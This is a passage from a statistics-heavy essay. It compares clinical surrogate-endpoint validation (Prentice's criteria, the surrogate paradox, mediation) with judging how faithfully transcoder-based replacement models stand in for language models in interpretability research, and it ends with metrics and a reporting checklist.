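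A surrogate that meets all four criteria meets them only for the treatments being compared. Prentice thought blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates, partly because a large prevention trial had changed blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without producing the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

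### The proportion explained

To confirm the fourth criterion, researchers must show that no effect of treatment remains once they take $S$ into account. A small trial will often find no remaining effect simply because it is small. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, therefore proposed measuring how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for:

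$$\text{PE} = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of treatment on $T$, and $\beta_S$ is the effect after adjusting for $S$, which means comparing treated and untreated patients with similar values of $S$. If $S$ captures the whole effect, $\beta_S$ is zero and PE is 1.

They tried this on a trial of the cholesterol drug cholestyramine in 3,806 men. Heart attacks or deaths from heart disease occurred in 8.8% of the placebo group and 6.9% of the treated group, a difference of −0.261 on the log-odds scale. Adjusting for cholesterol after one year shrank it to −0.131. So

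$$\text{PE} = 1 - \frac{-0.131}{-0.261} \approx 0.50,$$

and cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91, or from 7% to 591% of the effect.

The interval is so wide because PE divides by $\beta$, and the trial's estimate of $\beta$ was only about twice its standard error. Values near zero were therefore plausible, and dividing by them can produce almost any PE. Freedman and his co-authors concluded that the treatment effect should be at least four standard errors from zero. If a surrogate truly explained the whole effect under conditions like those of the cholestyramine trial, researchers would have a 39% chance of showing that it explained at least half when the treatment effect was two standard errors from zero. That chance would rise to 92% at four standard errors, but the chance of showing that it explained at least three quarters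 would still be only 25%.

Buyse and Molenberghs found the same problem in a trial of interferon for an eye disease, with 190 patients. Loss of vision at six months strongly predicted loss at one year, with the odds of the later loss about 19 times higher in patients who had the earlier one. PE was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Ten times as many patients with the same results would have narrowed the interval to 0.22 to 0.75. But they point out that anyone who has measured the effect on $T$ that precisely no longer needs a surrogate.

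PE is also not a true proportion, because it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a drug raises survival by 2 percentage points overall, but among patients with equal $S$ the treated ones do 1 point worse. Then $\text{PE} = 1 - (-1/2) = 1.5$, and the surrogate "explains" 150% of the benefit. If treated patients with equal $S$ instead do 3 points better, PE is −0.5. Such values can occur without measurement error. For example, a drug that helps through $S$ but harms by another route can have an adjusted effect with the opposite sign to its overall effect.

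A perfect correlation does not fix this. For normally distributed endpoints on a standard scale, Buyse and Molenberghs show that

$$\text{PE} = \rho\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the effect of treatment on $S$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $S$ and $T$ within a treatment group. If $\rho = 1$ but the treatment moves $S$ twice as far as $T$, PE is 2. They preferred to report the two ingredients separately: $\rho$, which describes individual patients, and the ratio $\beta/\alpha$, which converts an effect on the surrogate into an effect on the outcome. A single trial usually measures that ratio badly too, which is one reason statisticians turned to collections of trials.

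### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can make $T$ worse even though it improves $S$ and a better $S$ leads to a better $T$. *Criteria for surrogate end points* named this the surrogate paradox. The simplest cause is a harmful side effect that bypasses $S$, as probably happened in CAST, but the paradox can also occur without such a side effect.

A hypothetical trial has 100 patients on a drug and 100 on placebo. $S$ is either good or bad. In each group, 40 patients are dependent on $S$, meaning that they live if it is good and die if it is bad. The other 60 are resilient and live either way. The doctors can't tell which patients are dependent.

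| | Placebo: good $S$ | Placebo: deaths | Drug: good $S$ | Drug: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dependent patients | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 resilient patients | 20 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| All 100 | 50 | 10 | 80 | 20 |

The drug doubles the number of deaths, even though $S$ looks like an excellent surrogate by the usual standards. Nobody with a good $S$ dies in either group, and the drug raises the share of patients with a good $S$ from 50% to 80%. But most of the improvement in $S$ occurs in resilient patients, who do not need it, while fewer dependent patients have a good $S$ on the drug than on placebo.

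Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, repeat an earlier invented example of this kind, about drugs for arrhythmia. The treatment makes a regular heartbeat 62 percentage points more likely, and a regular heartbeat raises survival by 30 points, but the treatment lowers survival by 5 points. They trace the problem to an unmeasured factor that influences both $S$ and $T$, like the division into dependent and resilient patients above. If there were no such factor, and the treatment affected $T$ only through a two-valued $S$, the effect on $T$ would be the product of the other two effects, about 19 points of extra survival.

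### Adjusting for a surrogate is not controlling it

An analyst who applied the fourth criterion to the imaginary trial would compare patients with equal $S$. Among those with a bad $S$, all 20 on the drug died, against 10 of 50 on placebo, because the drug changed which patients had a bad $S$. All 20 on the drug were dependent, while most of the 50 on placebo were resilient. The comparison would make the drug look highly toxic by some route other than $S$, though no such route exists.

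Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but it does not make subgroups alike if they are defined by something that happened after treatment. If doctors could set $S$ directly, patients with the same $S$ would do equally well on the drug and on placebo. But adjusting for $S$ only sorts patients by the $S$ they happened to have, which also sorts them by whatever else influences $S$.

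This error carries over to the proportion explained (PE). There are 70 patients with a bad $S$ and 130 with a good one, so the average adjusted effect is $0.35 \times 80 = 28$ percentage points of extra deaths, against 10 points unadjusted. PE is therefore $1 - 28/10 = -1.8$, although all the extra deaths came about through $S$. Freedman and colleagues' procedure begins by testing whether the treatment effect differs between levels of $S$. In a large enough trial, that test would correctly reject this surrogate, but it would not show why.

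For continuous measures the bias is easy to write down. In the regression that Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, use for the fourth criterion, the adjusted effect is

$$\beta_S = \beta - \alpha\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the slope that relates $T$ to $S$ among patients on the same treatment. That slope contains the effect of $S$ on $T$, but also the influence of anything that affects both. Suppose a drug raises $S$ by 1 unit, each unit truly raises $T$ by 0.3, and the drug does nothing else. Then $\beta = 0.3$. If a common cause pushes the observed slope up to 0.5, the adjusted effect is −0.2 and PE is about 1.67. The common cause has made $S$ a better predictor and has also invented a harmful side effect.

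Noise in $S$ has the opposite effect. Freedman and colleagues note that one cholesterol reading per man is a poor measure of his cholesterol over seven years. Noisy readings flatten the slope, so some of the treatment effect remains after adjustment even when the true cholesterol level explains all of it.

### Mediation and principal stratification

Two later approaches define the question in terms of what would happen to the same patient under different conditions. Mediation analysis separates the part of the effect that passes through $S$ from the part that does not. Let $T(z, s)$ be the outcome under treatment $z$ with the surrogate set to $s$, and let $S(z)$ be the value the surrogate would take under treatment $z$. On average over patients, the total effect is

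$$\underbrace{T(1,S(1)) - T(1,S(0))}_{\text{through } S} \;+\; \underbrace{T(1,S(0)) - T(0,S(0))}_{\text{by other routes}}.$$

The middle quantity, $T(1,S(0))$, describes a patient who takes the drug but whose surrogate behaves as if he had not. No trial can observe it directly. Le Coent, Legrand and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis*, estimate it for a blood marker of prostate cancer. They must assume that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and that the measured characteristics and random effects in their model account for every common cause of the marker and the outcome. They then divide the treatment's effect through $S$ by its total effect. They report that researchers typically accept a surrogate when this share exceeds 0.8, though no threshold is agreed.

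In the imaginary trial, survival is 80% on the drug, 90% on the drug with the placebo values of $S$, and 90% on placebo. The whole loss of 10 points passes through $S$, so the correct share is exactly 1 and $S$ is a perfect surrogate by the 0.8 standard. The harm does pass through $S$, as mediation analysis shows, but a doctor who sees only that $S$ improved on average will still wrongly conclude that the drug improves survival.

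Principal stratification divides patients by how their own surrogate would respond to treatment, which avoids setting $S$ to any value. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that if $S$ is a good surrogate, treatment should have little or no effect on $T$ in patients whose $S$ would be the same with or without treatment, and some effect in patients whose $S$ would change. Treatment cannot change a patient's group, so comparisons within a group are still randomised. But researchers can observe only one of each patient's two values of $S$, so they have to infer the other from measurements taken before treatment, or from an assumption such as that the drug never makes $S$ worse.

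Suppose that in the imaginary trial the drug worsens $S$ in ten dependent patients, improves it in 40 resilient ones and changes nobody else's. The surrogate passes again, because the 50 patients with an unchanged $S$ live or die exactly as they would have on placebo, and all ten extra deaths fall in the group whose $S$ changed. *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, by Gilbert and Hudgens, gives a finer version that measures how well effects on $S$ predict effects on $T$. It could expose the problem, since the 40 patients whose $S$ improved gained nothing and the ten whose $S$ worsened all died. But an analyst who assumed that the drug never worsens $S$ would have ruled out those ten patients, and the overall rise from 50% to 80% would not contradict that assumption.

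### Conditions that rule the paradox out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox. With superscripts for the treatment received, they are:

- $P(T^z > t \mid S^z = s)$ rises with $s$. Patients with a higher $S$ tend to do better.
- $P(S^1 > s) \ge P(S^0 > s)$ for every $s$. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of $S$ upwards.
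- $P(T^1 > t \mid S^1 = s) \ge P(T^0 > t \mid S^0 = s)$ for every $s$. Among patients with equal $S$, the treated ones do at least as well.

If untreated patients had the treated group's values of $S$, their outcomes would be no worse, because those values are higher, which is better. If treated patients then replaced them at each value of $S$, outcomes would again be no worse, by the last condition. The imaginary trial violates this condition, since 80% of untreated patients with a bad $S$ survive and none of the treated ones do.

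A treatment can raise the average of $S$ and still lower survival. Suppose survival is 20%, 80% and 90% when $S$ is 0, 1 and 2. Every untreated patient is at level 1, and the drug moves a quarter of them down to 0 and the rest up to 2. The average of $S$ rises from 1 to 1.5, but survival falls from 80% to 72.5%. This example meets all four of Prentice's criteria.

Checking the last of the three conditions requires true outcomes from treated patients, which a new trial of a surrogate doesn't have. Yin and colleagues found a condition that does without them. They assume that $S$ and $T$ each have two values and, in the basic version, that the treatment acts only through $S$. Let $\gamma$ be the average effect on $T$ of changing $S$ from bad to good, known from earlier research. The paradox is impossible if $\gamma$ exceeds the smaller of

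$$2P(T{=}1,S{=}1 \mid Z{=}0) + P(T{=}0,S{=}0 \mid Z{=}0)$$

and

$$P(S{=}0 \mid Z{=}1) + P(T{=}1,S{=}1 \mid Z{=}0).$$

In the imaginary trial, these values are 1.1 and 0.7. A good $S$ saves 40 patients in 100, so $\gamma$ is 0.4 and the paradox remains possible. If the condition fails, some pattern of hidden causes would produce the same data even though the treatment was harmful. Ruling this out requires knowing that $S$ has a large beneficial effect on $T$, not just that the effect is beneficial.

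*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* handles the same uncertainty cautiously. It considers a range of ways in which a patient's treated and untreated outcomes might be related, and chooses the use of $S$ that performs best in the worst of those cases. When the data don't rule out that $S$ is misleading, its weight shrinks towards zero, so it is effectively ignored. This caution weakens prediction when the surrogate is sound.

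Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, object that it is arguably irrelevant whether such conditions held in the validation trials, since those trials measured $T$ and would have shown any paradox. They focus instead on the next trial, and estimate the probability that its treatment is harmful, given its surrogate results and a set of completed trials. They call this the resilience probability, though a high value means high risk. Their method fits an average curve linking $S$ to $T$ in each treatment group, randomly varies the curves many times by amounts that match the variation between past trials, and counts how often the predicted effect on $T$ is negative.

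Hsiao and Parast tested the method on schizophrenia data, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate trial and using a short symptom questionnaire as the surrogate for a longer one. The estimate was 0.15 (standard error 0.345) for a psychiatrist whose patients had shown the paradox and 0.02 (standard error 0.308) for one whose patients had not. The standard errors are far larger than the difference between the estimates, so the example can't show that the method distinguishes the two cases, although Hsiao and Parast take it as support.

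### What the criteria require of a replacement model

For a replacement model, $Z$ records whether researchers made an intervention, $S$ is the replacement model's output and $T$ is the original network's output. Giving the same answers as the original on ordinary prompts satisfies only Prentice's third criterion, that $S$ predicts $T$. Extra heartbeats also satisfied this criterion because they predicted death. A lookup table could match the original network on every prompt it stores, but it would have no features to suppress.

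Prentice's fourth criterion concerns the response to interventions. Suppose that suppressing "Texas" in the Dallas example lowers the replacement model's probability of "Austin" from 80% to 30%, and that suppressing "capital" does the same. To meet the criterion, the original model should also respond equally to both. If its probability falls to 30% in one case but only to 70% in the other, the replacement model's output misses part of what the interventions did. A replacement model that passed this test for place names would still need to be tested again for features about other things, such as a user's intentions.

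Researchers can easily run thousands of prompts, so they can usually measure the effect on the original precisely enough to avoid the very wide confidence intervals of Freedman's measure. But the problem of common causes gets worse. The replacement model's output has no influence on the original's. The two agree because they process the same prompt and because researchers trained the transcoders to imitate the original's layers, so their correlation comes entirely from common causes. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of an effect passes through the replacement model's output, although one can ask this about feature activations inside the original, where the error term accounts for whatever the features don't explain.

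Researchers can intervene on the original network while holding any of those activations at the values they had without the intervention, a case that no clinical trial can observe. Because they set the values directly, they don't have to assume that they have measured every common cause. But they have to watch for combinations of activations that the network would never produce on its own, since its behaviour in such a state may be poor evidence of how it normally operates.

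Researchers can also do principal stratification by counting. They can run every prompt through both models, with and without the intervention, and pick out the prompts on which the replacement model's output did not change. The original model's output should not change on those prompts either. On the rest, the two outputs should move in the same direction.

Averages can hide a failure of that last requirement. An intervention meant to reduce harmful answers might do so on most prompts in the replacement model, yet make the original model more harmful overall. This could happen if the improvements fell on prompts that the original already answered safely, while its answers to a smaller number of risky prompts got worse. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the two models separately on each kind of prompt. They also need to check that the original does no worse with the intervention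 on prompts where the intervention doesn't change the replacement model's answer.

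## Measuring the reconstruction gap

Agreement on ordinary prompts meets only the third of Prentice's criteria, but researchers should still check it first, because the check takes little work and a surrogate that fails it isn't worth testing further. They can measure the reconstruction gap at the output of each MLP layer and at the network's final prediction, and a surrogate can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) calls closeness at the layers "reconstruction" and closeness at the final prediction "replacement".

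### Four measures

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With $y$ for the true output of an MLP layer, $\hat{y}$ for the transcoder's version and $\bar{y}$ for the average of $y$ over many tokens,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|^2}.$$

A perfect transcoder scores 0, one that always outputs the average scores 1, and a worse one scores above 1. Some researchers report $R^2 = 1 - \text{FVU}$ instead. Dividing by the variance matters because MLP outputs differ greatly in scale. In the image model that *DifFRACT* examines, their typical size varied 13-fold across layers and processing steps, so the squared errors of equally good reconstructions could differ by a factor of about 170.

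Cosine similarity is often reported with FVU, but it compares only the direction of two vectors. If $y$ averages zero, an output with the right direction but 2.5 times the right size has a cosine of 1 and an FVU of 2.25. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 and $R^2$ (equal to $1 - \text{FVU}$) mostly between 0.89 and 0.95 for image classifiers.

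A surrogate with a high $R^2$ can still lose a whole computation, because $R^2$ counts all variation equally, whether or not the network uses it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that had learned to recognise an easy feature and a hard one. When its activations were reduced to the two directions in which they varied most, the network still recognised the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard one.

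The other three measures compare final predictions. Let $p(w)$ and $q(w)$ be the probabilities that the original and the surrogate give to $w$ as the next token. The added cross-entropy loss is the extent to which the surrogate predicts real text worse than the original does:

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{text}}\big[\log p(w) - \log q(w)\big].$$

The KL divergence compares the two sets of probabilities with each other, whatever the text's next word happens to be:

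$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

Top-token agreement is the share of $N$ prompts on which both models have the same favourite:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_w p_i(w) = \arg\max_w q_i(w)\Big].$$

Suppose that on the Dallas prompt the original gives "Austin" 80%, "Dallas" 10% and everything else 10%, while the surrogate gives them 45%, 35% and 20%. The two models agree on the top token, although the surrogate is far less sure of it. The KL divergence is about 0.27, using natural logarithms. If the text continues with "Austin", the added loss is 0.58. If the text mistakenly continues with "Dallas", the added loss is −1.25, and the surrogate appears to be the better model. Over a long text, these positive and negative values can cancel, so an average added loss near zero doesn't show that the two models behave alike.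 KL divergences at different tokens can't cancel because they are never negative.

KL divergence can be small even when the surrogate badly misestimates the probability of a rare output, which matters for safety. Suppose the original has a 0.1% chance of continuing with a dangerous instruction, and the surrogate has a 0.01% chance but otherwise behaves identically. The surrogate understates this probability tenfold, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.0014. A developer who cares about a rare output should compare its probability in the two models directly.

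### One layer at a time, or all of them

A researcher can swap in one transcoder and leave the other layers alone, or swap them all. Swapping one makes the surrogate look better than it is. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the surrogate's residual stream and the original's just before some MLP layer, where the original's stream is $x$, and let $e$ be the layer's error term. After the layer, the difference is

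$$\delta_{\text{next}} = \delta + \big[\text{TC}(x+\delta) - \text{TC}(x)\big] - e.$$

If this is the only layer replaced by a transcoder, $\delta$ is zero at its input, so the bracketed term is zero and the transcoder receives the same kind of input it was trained on. If the earlier layers are transcoders too, $\delta$ is non-zero, so each layer adds a new error and also changes the errors from earlier layers. The altered stream also changes the outputs of the attention layers.

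For example, suppose that replacing any one of 18 layers adds an error of size 1, and that each layer enlarges any existing difference by 10%. Replacing a single layer leaves a final difference of between 1 and 5, depending on how early the layer comes. Replacing all 18 leaves a difference of about 12 if the errors point in unrelated directions, and about 46 if they all point the same way. Real layers may also shrink some differences, so the only way to find the total error is to run the model with every layer replaced.

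*DifFRACT* includes such a test on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that removes noise by running the same network four times. The first 19 blocks of the network process text and image in separate streams, each with its own MLP layers. The researchers trained transcoders for the 32 MLP layers in 16 of these blocks and left the rest of the network unchanged, including 38 later blocks. At the end of training, the FVU was between 0.04 and 0.30 for the image layers and between 0.001 and 0.011 for the text layers. The researchers attribute the low text figures to simpler computation in those layers. Padding may also have lowered them, since the software pads every prompt to 512 tokens and most of the text positions in the average were filler.

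*DifFRACT* then swapped in the transcoders at all 32 layers at once, without error terms, and generated images for 512 prompts. Compared in compressed form, before a decoder turns them into pixels, the surrogate's outputs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original's and a mean squared difference of 0.479. In ten sample images, the surrogate kept the layout, object positions and style, but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. *DifFRACT* concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. That is reasonable for claims about where the model places objects, but much less so for claims about how it draws textures such as fur.

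Rounding would reduce the similarity slightly even with a perfect surrogate. When the researchers added the error terms back at one of the four steps, only rounding differences remained. Doing this at the last step gave a cosine of 1.000. Doing it at the first step gave 0.985, because the original network amplified the rounding differences over the remaining three steps. Rounding can therefore account for only a small part of the drop to 0.784.

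### How the choice of prompts moves the match rate

For their 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active. The number of active features should be reported with the error because a transcoder can usually reduce its error by using more features, but this makes the result harder to read.

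Ameisen and colleagues measured the 18-layer model's 50% match rate on prompts from the Pile, a public collection of varied text, keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. In one prompt, a lab has a little money to pay students to stay and work "over the", and the next word is "summer". The filter removes easy tokens, on which almost any surrogate would agree with the original, so the match rate on unfiltered text is probably higher. This is not certain, because the filter also removes tokens that the original got wrong, many of which would probably have been hard to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives the figure as about 50% of prompts from the Pile and does not mention the filter.

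Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of AI agents that store facts about their users. They tested replacement models for four sizes of Qwen-3. Top-token agreement was 98.7% for the smallest and largest models and 97.3% for the two in between. The KL divergence over the 100 highest-scoring tokens averaged below 0.003. They used per-layer transcoders, which matched the original model less often than cross-layer transcoders in a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested Qwen-3 transcoders from the same published collection and describe them as weak.

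The prompts probably explain much of the contrast. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, all from fixed templates that end just before the answer. In one task the model chooses whether to add, update or delete a stored fact or do nothing, so only four answers are sensible. In another it answers a question from a memory in the prompt, and the original attention layers can copy the answer from there. The sample is also small. A rate of 98.7% means 148 matches out of 150, which is compatible with a true rate between about 95% and nearly 100%.

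The choice of prompts alone can greatly change how closely a surrogate appears to match the original. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 99% of easy tokens and 50% of hard ones would score 50% on a test with only hard tokens, 89% on text in which four tokens in five are easy, and 99% on a template with only easy tokens. The two studies also used different networks and transcoders, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 50% and 98.7% comes from the prompts. Testing both sets of prompts on the same surrogate would isolate their effect.

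Mao and colleagues found no sign that the smallest model's MLP layers take part in extracting facts, and they argue that their 98.7% match rate rules out a poor transcoder as the reason. They don't state whether they included error terms when they measured that rate. If they left them out, the argument has some force, because the top token on those prompts then rarely depended on anything the transcoders had missed. Error terms would have supplied whatever was missing, so a match rate measured with them would give the argument no support.

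### When the two kinds of measure disagree

Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with a simple baseline, the original network's neurons with the weaker activations set to zero. The transcoders did better on every measure. In October 2026 Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, keeping a fixed number of the most active neurons in each layer. This baseline did very badly at first, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1, probably because the model rescales each MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, so removing neurons distorted the scale.

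Shabalin and Piotrowski then added a small correction to the pruned output $y_k$ of each layer:

$$\hat{y} = W y_k + b.$$

The correction keeps the same neurons active and changes only what they contribute. For Gemma 3 4B, $W$ has about 6.6 million entries per layer, compared with more than a billion weights in a transcoder with 262,000 features. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still a substantially higher FVU, so they would be the better surrogate if judged by replacement but not by reconstruction.

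The reversal appeared across the models tested. A further correction, a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output, reduced the neurons' FVU but did not improve their KL divergence. In the comparison across models, this correction also brought the neurons' FVU below that of the transcoders.

The two measures can disagree because they weight errors differently. For a small error $e$ in one layer, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that converts a change in the layer's output into changes in the network's final scores for each token. Then

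$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_{w \sim p}\big[(Je)_w\big],$$

whereas FVU depends only on the length of $e$. A large error costs nothing in KL divergence if it lies in a direction that has no effect on the final scores, or that raises them all equally. A small error in the direction that separates "Austin" from "Dallas" can cost a great deal.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the network's behaviour. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they trained the neurons' correction partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons won, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. A fairer comparison would give the transcoders the same correction and training. The result does show that the baseline in the earlier comparison was too easy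 to beat, since a modest adjustment changed which method won.

### Unfamiliar inputs

All these measures are averages over a set of inputs, usually one that resembles the transcoder's training text. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the original and have large errors on other inputs.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, had already shown this with older kinds of surrogate. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to predict the right closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier positions the second attention layer draws on, for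 instance by keeping only the few directions in which those vectors varied most.

With four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on nesting patterns from the training data. On patterns absent from that data, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have concluded that the network had memorised patterns, when it had learned something close to a general rule.

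Another simplification restricted the attention layer to the single position with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. For a safety claim, a surrogate that does better than the original is more dangerous than one that does worse, because it hides a weakness of the original.

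Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested larger models, trained to complete Java code, on other programming languages. The gaps were wider for predictions that follow a strict rule and narrower for those that can be guessed from nearby characters. These surrogates were simplified attention layers, so we can infer little about transcoders from the sizes of the gaps.

*Learned feature representations*, a later paper on hard and easy features, suggests one cause. A simplification fitted to familiar data keeps what varies most there, so it can lose a feature that varies little in familiar text but may decide the answer in unfamiliar text. For transcoders, the clearest example comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but error nodes made up almost the whole graph over the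 scrambled words, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. This is a single prompt, but it is the kind that safety teams most need to understand.

Whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends on the transcoder's training text as well as the network's. Ameisen and colleagues trained the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a mixture of ordinary text and the material used to turn the model into an assistant. If they had used only ordinary text, normal conversations with the assistant would have counted as unfamiliar.

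A surrogate's match rate can fall on new inputs even if its errors are no larger. The original may be less confident on those inputs, with two or three tokens almost tied for first place, so a tiny error can change which token ranks first. Comparing old and new inputs on which the original is equally confident separates this effect from a real loss of accuracy.

### A reporting checklist

Researchers who draw conclusions from a replacement model should report:

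- Which layers they replaced, and the results with all of them replaced at once and no error terms. Results for single layers are useful for finding the weak ones, but can't stand in for the full test.
- The FVU of every layer, with the average number of active features per token. An average over layers can hide one that fails completely.
- The KL divergence and the top-token agreement for the full replacement, and the added loss on real text. If they calculated the KL divergence over only some of the tokens, they should give the number.
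- The source and number of the prompts, every filter they applied, and the match rate at different levels of the original's confidence, with a margin of error.
- The same measures on three sets of inputs: unfiltered ordinary text, the prompts that the conclusion is about, and prompts that differ from the transcoder's training text in some stated way.
- The prompts with the largest KL divergence, since a good average is compatible with a few complete failures. For a claim about a rare output, they should also give its probability in both models.
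- The scores of simple baselines on the same prompts. One should replace each MLP output with its average, to show how much of the match comes from attention alone. Another should use the original's most active neurons with a trained correction, as many of them as there are active features. Whatever training the correction receives, the transcoder should receive too. Where only a few answers are possible, always guessing the most common one is a baseline as well.

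## Accounting for the error terms

Attribution graphs come from the local replacement model, which uses error terms to fill the reconstruction gap. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that this model matches the original network only on the prompt from which the error terms were calculated. A conclusion drawn from the graph therefore depends on how much of the output comes from the error terms, and on whether those terms would stay the same if something in the network changed.

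### What freezing the error assumes

Suppose an MLP layer outputs a single number, which is 1 on some prompt. A transcoder that reconstructs it as 0.9 needs an error term of 0.1, and one that reconstructs it as −3 needs an error term of 4. With the error terms added, both surrogates output exactly 1, even though they model the layer's computation very differently. An exact match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the surrogate and the original share a mechanism.

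The two surrogates differ once something changes. With $y$ for the layer's true output, $\hat{y}$ for the reconstruction and $e$ for the error term, an intervention earlier in the network has the effect

$$y = \hat{y} + e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta y = \Delta\hat{y} + \Delta e.$$

The local replacement model keeps $e$ at its original value, so the change it predicts, $\Delta\hat{y}$, is right only if $\Delta e = 0$. Doctors who prescribed encainide similarly assumed that the drug would calm the heartbeat and leave the rest of the patient's risk unchanged.

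A layer that computes $f(x) = |x|$ shows how this can go wrong. Its transcoder computes $0.9 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x)$, perhaps because the training text rarely produced a negative $x$. On the prompt under study $x = 1$, so the reconstruction is 0.9 and the error term is 0.1. An intervention then moves $x$ to a new value:

| New $x$ | True change $\Delta y$ | Predicted change $\Delta\hat{y}$ | Change in the error $\Delta e$ |
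|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| −2 | +1 | −0.9 | +1.9 |

The local replacement model's prediction is nearly right for the small move to 0.5. For the move to −1, it predicts that the output will fall almost to zero, but the output doesn't change. For the move to −2, it gets even the direction of the change wrong.

Prentice's decisive criterion requires that, once the surrogate's response is known, knowing the intervention adds no information about the true response. The criterion holds if the error never changes. It also holds for all moves to a positive $x$, where the error does change, because the true change is always the predicted change divided by 0.9, and a researcher who knew this could correct the prediction. It fails for negative values of $x$, because the predicted change is always −0.9 while the true change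 may be −0.5, 0 or +1, so no correction can recover the true change from the predicted one.

The size of the error term on the original prompt does not reveal this problem. A transcoder that computed $\text{ReLU}(x)$ would have no error at all at $x = 1$, yet it would be wrong by a full unit at $x = -1$. Conversely, one that computed $|x| - 5$ would have an error term of 5 on every prompt and would predict every change perfectly. For a small change $\delta$ in the input,

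$$\Delta e \approx \big[f'(x) - \text{TC}'(x)\big]\,\delta,$$

so the accuracy of a prediction depends on whether the transcoder has the same slope as the layer. The training loss compares only outputs, so it rewards matching slopes only indirectly, through accuracy on neighbouring inputs.

Researchers can measure $\Delta e$ by running the original network with and without the intervention, applying the transcoder to the layer's input in both runs, and subtracting. The edit does not change the error of the layer where they make it, because they add the change in the features to that layer's original output. The assumption can fail in later layers, whose inputs have changed. The size of $\Delta e$ relative to $\Delta\hat{y}$ is a useful figure for each of those layers. In the example, this ratio is 0.11 for the move to 0.5 and 1 for the move to −1. A high ratio is only a warning, because the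 change in the error may lie in a direction that does not affect the rest of the network.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. To calculate them, they take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of all edges arriving at the same node, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, then

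$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of any node on any other. Each path counts for the product of its edges, and $B$ adds up all the paths between two nodes.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the input tokens through features, without starting at an error node:

$$R = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{input tokens}} B_{\text{output},\,i}.$$

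Every path traced backwards from the output ends at an input token or an error node, so the error nodes account for the remaining $1 - R$. If the graph has several candidate next tokens, the score is an average over them, weighted by their probabilities.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node $t$ that has inputs, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of its input that comes directly from error nodes, and let $I_t$ be its influence on the output, with the output itself counting as 1. Then

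$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}.$$

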